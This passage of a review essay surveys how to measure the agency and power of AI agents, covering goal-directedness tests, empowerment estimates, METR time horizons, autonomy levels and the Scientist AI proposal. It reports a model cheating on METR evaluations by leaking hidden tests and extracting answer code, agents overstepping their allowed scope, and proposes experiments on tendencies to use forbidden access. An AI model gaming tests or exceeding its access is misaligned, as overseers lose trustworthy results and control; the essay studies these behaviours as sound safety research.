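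The boundary between a model and its tools can also move as technology develops. *AgentOrchestra* (2025) observes that models can gradually absorb tools into their parameters, which turns a tool into an ability of the model. If a later model learned to choose the doors itself, evaluators who tested only the model each time would be comparing a system that makes requests with one that opens doors.

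#### Finding a boundary in the data

One way to look for a boundary is to find a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the statistical interaction between a system and its environment. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) suggests that researchers could use data to infer such boundaries between people and computers, but emphasises that the boundary can move, as when a skilled craftsman picks up a specialised tool. There is also more than one boundary to find. The model's requests and replies might form a blanket around the model, while its program's contact with the doors helps to form another around the model and program together.

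Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, instead count a group as a single agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does. Their main example is a learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses whatever action the critic predicts will earn the most reward, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the two together behave as if they do. Someone who examined the parts separately could miss this goal.

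Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that prediction alone isn't quite enough. Anything is a perfect agent for a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, because nothing it does can be a mistake. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour also changes in some circumstances. This excludes a rock, but the actor, the critic and the pair can still all be agents at once, with different goals.

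### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends this point from boundaries to the rest of the definition of agency. Abel and colleagues split the conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues into four, and argue that checking any of them requires an arbitrary choice. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

Individuality requires a boundary between a system and its environment. If a learning system uses a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers, which would make the earlier layers part of the environment. This choice can change important quantities, including the optimal policy.

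An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Kenton and his co-authors offer a causal test for roughly this property, but a system that counts as an agent under one plausible choice of variables may not count as one under another.

The third condition is having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to convince everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or useful explanations.

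Finally, an agent has to adapt. A program might always go left at a red light and right at a green one. This counts as adapting if any change in output does, but not if adapting means learning to respond differently to the same light.

Abel and colleagues describe this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. They argue convincingly that each condition requires a choice, but less convincingly that the choices are arbitrary. Attributing a goal to the broken thermostat predicts nothing beyond "it is stuck at 20°C", so Dennett's criterion gives a reason to reject the attribution. Similarly, a causal model that includes the ice under the mouse gives an experimenter more ways to test what the mouse is doing than one that omits it. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames, though they say it is unclear which principles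 are defensible.

Some of the disagreement also comes from treating agency as a yes-or-no question. Researchers can report how much a goal improves predictions, or how much a system changes its behaviour, without deciding how much is enough to make it an agent. They still have to choose a boundary and a set of possible goals. Measuring power also requires a boundary, as well as a list of outcomes to distinguish, but it doesn't require a view about the system's goals.

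#### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's question about the mouse and its cheese arises for every goal. One can always add a condition, such as a certain margin of victory in a tennis match, and they see no general way to tell whether a system is pursuing the goal with that condition or without it.

The choice of goal affects the score. A system that always fetches outcome 3 from behind the sixteen doors has a MEG of 4 bits for that outcome, like the robot with the jammed wheel, but only 2 bits for the goal of fetching any of outcomes 1 to 4. The narrower goal fits better, but the system might have had no reason to try the other three. An experimenter could remove outcome 3 and see whether the system then tries to fetch one of them. Each test can settle only one of endless possible distinctions, but most of these don't matter in practice. A bank, for example, doesn't need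 to know whether a burglar wants cash in general or the particular notes in its vault.

Another approach is to look for the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result does not support a conclusion that strong. A network's weights determine how it classifies every input, so unless the two tasks produced networks that behave alike, the weights contained the information and the classifier failed to extract it. Sorting inputs into two groups is also a very limited example of having a goal.

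Their other objection to inspecting internal states is more persuasive. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. Its internal state would then match many goals, and an observer would have to check what is yellow in its surroundings to tell which one it is pursuing.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard therefore propose watching how systems behave in realistic simulations. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in appropriate settings.

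### Whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, regardless of anyone's interests. Gold is a standard example, while weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is just a plant that someone doesn't want. Some writers on AI safety argue that agency is more like being a weed. Human behaviour comes from many impulses, emotions and habits, and they see "agent" as a convenient summary of it. They compare this to Derek Parfit's view that there is no deep fact about whether someone is the same person as before, only facts about how their memories, character and so on are connected. Likewise, once one knows how a system forms plans, responds to change and maintains itself, there may be no further fact about whether it is an agent.

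They worry that people who treat agency as a natural kind will also assume it has a perfect form, usually maximising a utility function, and will expect AI systems to approach that form. A summary that works well for people could then lead to bad predictions about machines.

One reply is that a concept is justified if it is useful in science, and that agency is as useful as many concepts in biology. Another is that evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce systems that pursue goals, so the category isn't merely a human invention. The post *We are confused about agency* compares agency to life. Living things share principles such as evolution by natural selection but use many different mechanisms, and the post predicts that agency will be similar. A critic replied in the comments that the flaws in current theories suggest that a much better one remains to be found, as Einstein's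 theory did when physicists used older concepts of space and time. The post's author sees no reason to expect such an elegant theory for agents with limited computing power.

The comparison with life seems the most plausible for now, though it is partly a guess about what future research will find. Researchers therefore can't assume that a score means the same thing in a mouse and a language model. If agency is a loose cluster of properties, a new kind of system may have some of them without the others, and researchers need to check the test again. A test that worked on familiar samples would probably work on new ones only if agency were more like gold.

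### Fixing the frame

A quantity that depends on a frame can still be measured. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, though neither is the passenger's true velocity, and anyone who uses the same frame will get the same answer. Two passengers' velocities can also be compared, as long as both are measured in the same frame.

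Agency and power can work in the same way. But while a passenger's velocity can be converted from one frame to the other by adding or subtracting the speed of the train, agency has no such simple rule. In the example with two programs, the model alone has a MEG of 4 bits in both cases, but the model and program together have either 1.05 or 4 bits. To convert the score, one has to know how the program works, which often means measuring again.

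This suggests some rules for reporting a measurement:

- State which tools, people and training processes are inside the boundary, and use the same boundary for agency and power. With the old program, subtracting the empowerment of the combined system from the MEG of the model alone would give 0, which is wrong for either boundary.
- Name the baseline, and give the score for at least one plausible alternative. "Ten bits against random turns and one bit against a typical driver" is much more informative than "ten bits".
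- List the goals and outcomes considered and how finely they were divided, along with any assumptions about what other agents would do.
- Say which comparisons hold in every frame tried. Replacing the old program increased one of the two scores and lowered neither, wherever the line was. The claim that it made the system more agentic held for only one of the lines.

The purpose of a measurement can also help determine its frame. Someone deciding whether to connect a model to a bank account should count only the model as the system and treat the account as a possible addition to its power. Someone deciding whether the connected system is safe to leave running overnight should also include the account, the software that approves payments and any employee who can stop a payment.

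## What measurements of present AI systems capture

An exact calculation of MEG or empowerment requires a complete model of actions and outcomes, which nobody has for a language model that can write any text, run programs and browse the web. Researchers therefore measure what is easier to observe, such as how tall a tower a model builds from simulated blocks or how many tasks it finishes. Most of these measurements mix agency, power and competence. A reader can interpret a result better by asking whether different goals, better skills or more access would have changed it.

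### How far a model uses its abilities

A model that does a task badly may be unable to do it well, or it may have the ability and not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. It criticises earlier measures, including MEG, for not separating this propensity from capability.

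Write R for the model's average result on a task, R₀ for the average result of random actions, and R_c for the best average result that a system with the model's abilities could get. Goal-directedness is then

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged what the model can do.

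The tasks take place in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model types commands to measure or stack them. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, and the model is told that it can measure repeatedly. For an 8 cm block, a single reading has a typical error of 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 readings reduces this to 0.2 cm. In the simplest task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

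R_c is the hard part, because nobody can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues predict it from a subtask:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of one block, as its only task, and record its errors.
2. Take the blocks from the full task and add errors drawn at random from step 1 to their true heights.
3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

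For example, with five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measurement errors would allow it to average 17.3 cm, but its towers average only 16.8 cm. It gains 1.8 cm over a random pair out of a possible 2.3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.8/2.3, or 0.78. A second model measures so badly that it could average only 16.5 cm, but it reaches that average, so it scores 1 despite building shorter towers.

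The other tasks are harder. In one, the model knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers that are as equal in height as possible. In another, it must also build the towers, while one action in five fails at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. In the last, it must do all of this and measure the heights itself. The matching subtasks test how many arrangements a model can think of, how accurately it evaluates them, whether it picks the best, and whether it can build an arrangement on request.

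Everitt and his co-authors tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but appeared to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

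GPT-4 and GPT-4o show why it matters to correct for ability. They had almost no trouble building a requested arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when it was one step in a larger task. They therefore fell further short of what their abilities allowed, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still far from what its abilities would have allowed.

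This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring relative agency in real systems, although it mostly corrects for competence. All the models had the same blocks and commands, so any difference in their power came from a difference in skill. The correction also divides rather than subtracts, which works here because the actual and attainable results are both heights in centimetres. Averaging R_c over many goals would give something like POWER for a system that knows only some of the available policies.

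The main weakness is that a model's results on the subtasks also depend on how fully it uses its abilities. If the first model in the example were equally careless when measuring a single block, its predicted average would drop to 16.8 cm and its goal-directedness would rise to 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. The drop in measurements supports this, but models could still be somewhat careless in the subtasks. A model must also see how the subtasks fit together. Judging by the logs, nearly all the models did, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

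The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, and if such a model stops measuring after one reading, it could be pursuing that goal very effectively. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system has few goals. The scores are also out of date. Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length before answering, but had to exclude them because the models kept inventing the environment's replies.

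*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses the same difficulty by testing an agent's abilities first and then altering its surroundings. The agent coped well with intermediate goals and with changes that left the task equally difficult. Harder tasks affected its behaviour, as expected of any system with limited skill. Irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected it, which is more informative about its agency because a system that firmly pursued the assigned goal would have ignored those cues.

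### Estimating power from records

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, approach such systems from the side of power. They want a measure that works without anyone having to write tasks and decide what counts as success. Their method, called EELMA, takes records of what an agent observed and did, and estimates

average over visited states s of I(A; S* | s),

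where A is the agent's action in state s and S* is the state it is in a random number of steps later. In practice, one neural network predicts later observations from the current observation alone and another uses the action as well. The better the second prediction is than the first, the more the action mattered. Before this, EELMA converts the text into lists of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same state.

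Song and colleagues call the result "effective empowerment". Unlike ordinary empowerment, it depends on what the agent actually does, so it is closer to influence than to power. As in the door example, a system that chooses at random can therefore score higher than one that always produces the same outcome.

Random behaviour should do worse in tasks with many steps, because later random moves soon undo the effect of an earlier one. Song and colleagues' experiments fit this. In small text-based puzzles where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, EELMA's estimates matched it well (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). When they removed the agent's instructions to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid with movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where the agent moves disks between rods. The agent's position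 and available moves stayed the same, so these drops reflect competence.

The same puzzles allow a comparison between effective empowerment and ordinary empowerment, which is the theoretical maximum. As Song and colleagues added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below that maximum, and average reward also fell. The maximum describes what the agent's position allows, and the gap shows how much of that the agent fails to use. This comparison helps more than effective empowerment alone in separating power from how an agent uses it, but it requires a complete model of the environment, which EELMA was designed to do without.

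The method was next applied to WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out errands on websites modelled on real ones. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four kinds of site, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward. On the shopping site there was no relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all the sites together, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures of how varied the agents' behaviour was had correlations of just −0.04 to 0.16. These results come from only four models, so they are suggestive at best.

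Some exceptions resemble the machine that arranges sand. On the forum tasks, Qwen had fairly high empowerment but poor results, because in 40 per cent of its runs it went to outside websites, such as the real Reddit. In a customer-service benchmark, the smallest of three models had the highest empowerment on retail tasks. It invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. None of the three models completed more than 7 per cent of these tasks. On airline tasks, where they completed about 30 per cent, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74.

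In a final experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could manage an online shop. An agent using GPT-4o that remembered one previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o without memory and GPT-4o-mini failed. Typing valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information is never negative, so the negative value is an approximation error.) Song and colleagues suggest using this measure to monitor agents for moments when they gain control over more than intended. This could be useful because nobody would have to list those moments in advance. But the estimate rises only if agents in the records go on to use their new access. If an agent obtained a password and saved it for later, its effective empowerment would not rise even though its power had already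 increased.

### Adjusting agency inside a model

Both of these methods rely on behaviour, which a system could alter while people are testing it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to look inside the language model (LLM is short for large language model). They divide agency into three dimensions, which they intend to be independent of intelligence:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences from task to task.
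- Independent operation: how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of asking.
- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy if necessary.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that reads some property from these numbers. Boddy and Joseph would train probes on scenarios that differ in, say, persistence. They would then change an agent's persistence by adding a multiple of a fixed vector v to the activations h:

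h → h + αv.

In the proposed "agency slider", a controller would adjust α until a second probe gave the desired reading on a scale from −1 to 1. An agent that runs critical infrastructure might be set to low rigidity and independence but high persistence. Regulators could set limits for each industry, insurers could charge more for higher settings, and governments could forbid settings above a certain level.

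Boddy and Joseph's approach is still a proposal. They report no experiments and acknowledge that it needs empirical validation. Chen and colleagues have already built a dashboard that lets people see and adjust a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It is uncertain whether the technique will carry over to a model's own tendency to persist, which is quite different from its representation of its user. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes on an agent to test whether information about its goal can be recovered from its activations before and after it reasons. Recovering that information falls well short of controlling how hard the agent pursues the goal.

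The claim that agency is independent of intelligence also needs testing. Finding a new strategy after the first one fails takes skill, so a probe trained on persistent agents might partly detect competent ones. Everitt and colleagues' tasks could test this well. If turning up the persistence slider raised goal-directedness without changing the model's errors on the isolated subtasks, it would be reasonable to say that the slider controls agency. If the errors changed too, the slider would be adjusting competence as well.

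A slider that passed this test would measure agency largely without measuring power, since taking away an agent's tools would not by itself change the probes. For the same reason, a legal cap on the slider's setting would not limit how much access a company gives the agent.

### Profiles and levels

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) classifies existing systems by judgement, scoring them from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy combines how much control a system has over its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity ranges from a single, direct aim to goals that the system generates for itself. Generality is the breadth of tasks the system can handle.

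| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Efficacy is the dimension closest to power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it on a grid of environments (simulated, mediated by people, or physical) and degrees of impact. Minor impact in the physical world, intermediate impact through people, and complete control of a simulation all score 3. AlphaGo scores 1 because it can affect only the game and can't change the rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment, scaled from 0 to 1, could determine the degree of impact, but they don't calculate it for any of the four systems.

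Goal complexity measures competence more than goal-directedness. A system gets a higher score mostly for its ability to break a difficult goal into parts and balance them. AlphaGo gets a 2 because it has only one goal, however consistently it pursues that goal.

The profiles also compare whole products. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 for efficacy, autonomy and goal complexity, but it is a better model and also has more access, so the table can't show which of these raised its scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that one model's profile may vary greatly with its environment and tools. Separating the two effects would require a row for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without tools.

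Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep the model and the tools fixed. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguish five roles for the user:

1. Operator: the user makes the plans and the agent helps on request, as Microsoft Copilot does.
2. Collaborator: both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any point. OpenAI's Operator is an example.
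3. Consultant: the agent takes the lead and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it gets stuck or needs permission, as with the programming agent Devin.
5. Observer: the user can watch the agent or switch it off, but nothing else.

A single agent could research a report at any of these levels. At level 3, for example, it would ask what the user wants in the final document, while at level 4 it would choose a format and ask the user to confirm it. The developer decides how much autonomy, in this sense, an agent has, and a very capable agent can have little of it.

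Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has low agency on their account, but high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. This kind of agency grows with the number of tools, so it is much closer to power. Neither term refers to how far goals explain the agent's behaviour.

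The "assisted evaluation" method for measuring an agent's autonomy separates autonomy from competence less clearly than the accompanying definition does. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. Otherwise, a user gives it gradually more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. An agent that completes 70 per cent of the tasks alone is therefore at level 5 if the threshold is 60 per cent but at a lower level if the threshold is 80 per cent, even though its design is the same. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much its developer designed it to ask for.

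Levels from different schemes are not interchangeable. In one scheme listed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, a "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the user and the agent is in charge. The choice of scheme has practical effects, because *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' five levels to sort companies' own agents by risk and requires stricter controls at higher levels. But Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that could earn money as soon as a user clicked "approve" would be about as risky as a level 5 agent that earned money alone, which is a reason for caution about sorting agents this way.

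People's judgements of how much an AI system caused can also depend on how much it decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. The AI carried out the hacking with the same efficacy in every version, but the versions differed in who had chosen the goal and the method. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 62 out of 100 on average when a person had chosen both, and at about 80 when the AI had chosen the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. If experts judge systems in a similar way, their scores for impact may partly reflect autonomy.

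### How long a task a system can complete

The best-known measurement of AI agents is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit research group. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed 50 per cent of the time. METR calculates it from performance on over a hundred software tasks. An agent may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, so the time horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

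Completing a long task takes competence, but it also takes persistence, and a single success rate doesn't separate them. Suppose a task has n steps. The agent gets each step right with probability c and carries on to the next with probability k, so it completes the task with probability (ck)ⁿ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(ck).

An agent that makes a mistake at one step in a hundred but never gives up has a horizon of 69 steps, and so does an agent that gives up at one step in a hundred but never makes a mistake. Better training in programming would help only the first, because the second already has the skill it needs. Everitt and colleagues' method could tell them apart, since the second agent would do perfectly on the individual steps.

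A third ingredient became important in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends on how one scores these attempts, as METR (2026) reports:

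| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The interval in the second row is very wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

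The rows differ partly because they assume different goals. An attempt that breaks the rules is a failure if the goal is to solve the task within them, but a success, and perhaps a very skilful one, if the goal is to pass the test. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been able to solve some of these tasks honestly, but METR couldn't find out because the model cheated instead. The figure of 11.3 hours may therefore be low because the model tends to cheat, not because it lacks ability. METR adds that the rate of cheating can depend on the prompts. The test environment matters too, since a model can exploit a bug only if there is one.

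Changing the tasks has had a smaller effect. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most results fell within the earlier confidence intervals. METR (2026) later tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The summary explicitly does not address whether the model has any particular alignment properties. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

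### Agents at work

Data from actual use are less artificial than test results. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's figures for the programming agents its researchers use. The agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Results varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs them.

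These success rates are well below what METR's estimates might suggest. Even on the strictest scoring, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent horizon at about 11 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He thinks one reason is that benchmark tasks need a clear, mechanical test of success, while real work is messier. That is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's researchers choose what to give the agents, and the company warns that they may have changed their choices as the models improved. If people give better agents harder work, the success rate will understate the improvement.

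In the same report, OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as one agent workday. Agent workdays per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 a day, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Researchers now delegate more work to agents, which increases the agents' influence even if each one is no more goal-directed than before. Running time isn't comparable with METR's hours, which measure human working time.

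Neither the success rates nor the workdays measure power. Two agents might both succeed at monitoring a training run 79 per cent of the time, but if one can only read the run's logs and the other can also stop the run, the second could do far more damage. To compare their power, OpenAI would have to publish what each agent can read, change, spend and switch off, and which of those actions need approval.

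### Varying access and model separately

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond the scope that their developers had set, which required both a way to do so and a tendency to take it. An investigator who knows only that an agent overstepped can't tell how much of the problem lay in each. A crossed experiment could separate them, by testing every model at every level of access:

1. Choose several models and several levels of access, such as reading files, changing them, and using an administrator's password. Build the resources as realistic imitations, and keep the tasks and instructions the same throughout.
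2. Estimate what each level of access makes possible by having experts, with the best tools available, look for the most that anyone could do with it. This is an estimate of power that doesn't depend on the models being tested.
3. Give each model permission to use the access, ask it to do so, and record how often it succeeds. This measures competence.
4. Give each model an ordinary task in which the access would help but the instructions forbid using it. Record how often the model tries, as well as how often it succeeds.

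Suppose model A tries to overstep in 2 per cent of runs and model B in 20 per cent. Either model's attempts succeed one time in ten with narrow access and nine times in ten with wide access. Model A then oversteps in 0.2 per cent of runs with narrow access and 1.8 per cent with wide access, while model B oversteps in 2 per cent and 18 per cent.

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2% | 1.8% |
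| Model B | 2% | 18% |

Wide access multiplies the rate by nine for the same model, and switching from model A to model B multiplies it by ten at the same level of access. Someone who tested model A only with wide access and model B only with narrow access would get 1.8 and 2 per cent, and might conclude that the models were about equally inclined to overstep. Comparing ChatGPT-3.5 with a tool-using Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same flaw, because both the model and its access differ.

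Recording attempts matters because successes can be rare. In 1,000 runs, model A with narrow access would make around 20 attempts on average, but there is about a 13 per cent chance that none would succeed. Step 3 is necessary because, if model B's attempts succeeded less often than model A's, a low rate of successful oversteps could hide a strong tendency to try.

A model's tendency to overstep may depend on its access. Carlsmith's employee was honest until theft became easy, and an AI agent might also try more often when it is more likely to succeed. If model B tried in 60 per cent of wide-access runs instead of 20 per cent, it would overstep in 54 per cent of those runs, three times the rate in the table. Evaluators could not have predicted this from tests with narrow access, but the experiment lets them detect it by comparing how often a model tries at each level of access. If the rate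 is constant, they can report one figure for the model's tendency and another for its access, at least within the range they tested. If it rises with access, they have to report the rate for each level separately, and they have little basis for guessing what the model would do with more access.

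## Building systems with much power and little agency

If a model's tendency to overstep stayed near zero at every level of access, its developers could give it wide access without worrying much about what it would try to do. *The Strong Tools Hypothesis*, part of the online framework that multiplies agency by power, proposes that people could build AI systems that accomplish many difficult tasks without coherently pursuing goals or planning far ahead. Such a system would have hardly any goals, so nobody would have to align them with human values.

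The page's examples include search engines, databases and compilers, which translate programs into instructions that a machine can run. These tools keep no goals from one request to the next, work on whatever the user specifies and can produce only a narrow range of outputs. The page gives Google Search an agency score of about 0.1 and autonomous coding agents about 0.6, without explaining where the numbers come from. The examples show that a very useful system can have little agency when people can specify the task in advance. They are weaker evidence about open-ended work, such as running a research project, which may require planning. According to the page, nobody knows how far capability can grow without agency growing too.

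Much of the power in these examples also belongs to the people who control the systems. A compiler can do only one thing with a given program, but its maintainers could insert a flaw into every program it translates.

Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model (2019) applies a similar idea to AI as a whole. He describes a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Developing new services is another such task, so the collection could become superintelligent without containing a single general agent. Companies already divide up work in a similar way. But services can combine into a system with a goal that none of them has, as the actor and critic in a learning system do. Something must also decide which service to call next, and that may be an agent.

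### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, affordances (the scope of a system's possible actions) and goal-directedness. This definition is broader than one based on goal-directedness alone, since affordances are close to power and intelligence is close to competence. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two, in case one restriction fails.

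Bengio and his co-authors call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning. A classifier trained with the usual logarithmic score has no such preference, because it does best by reporting the true probability p of a class. If its designers give that class double weight, it does best by reporting 2p/(1 + p), which is 67 per cent when the true probability is 50 per cent. Bengio and his co-authors count this as a preference, but it is a very limited one, because the classifier still doesn't choose its answers for their effects.

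They consider the system's affordances minimal because it may output only its best estimate of a probability. This rule restricts the system's policy more than its power. A probability given to three decimal places can take 1,001 values, so a dishonest program in the same position would have nearly 10 bits of freedom in every answer. If governments relied on those answers, the program could have enormous power.

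The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then averages over the theories to answer questions. If two equally good theories put the risk of an action at 40 per cent and 0, it should report 20 per cent instead of betting on one theory. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal version with three stages:

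1. Sort the data into facts and claims. Most text goes in as "someone wrote X". The plain statement "X" is reserved for things like measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth is unknown.
2. Train a Predictor to estimate how probable each statement is, given the data. When it explains why someone wrote X, it must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation.
3. Use separate, inspectable code, called the Scaffold, to decide which answers to release.

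Suppose a thousand websites claim that a supplement cures colds. A system that imitates text might learn to repeat the claim, but the Predictor should treat the websites' claims as data that could be explained by either a real effect or an advertising campaign.

#### Predicting without steering

A forecast can change what it predicts. If people hear that a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing, they may leave their money there, and the bank will probably survive. If they hear 95 per cent, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Either forecast could prove accurate, so a system that learned from the results of its own forecasts might learn to give forecasts that make the world more predictable.

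Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this with "consequence-invariant" training, which forbids selecting a Predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor can still estimate the effects of publishing each forecast. When several forecasts would each prove accurate if published, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules, such as picking the one least likely to lead to harm. The choice still affects the bank, but people can read the rule used to make it.

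They illustrate the formal condition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with the published forecast influencing the direction. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat mirror-image situations symmetrically, so if it pushes the number up from 5, it must push it down from −5. It therefore can't steer the number towards 10 from every starting point, but it could steer it towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the situation has.

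The Scaffold also contains a guardrail. For a specified harm H, it withholds an answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

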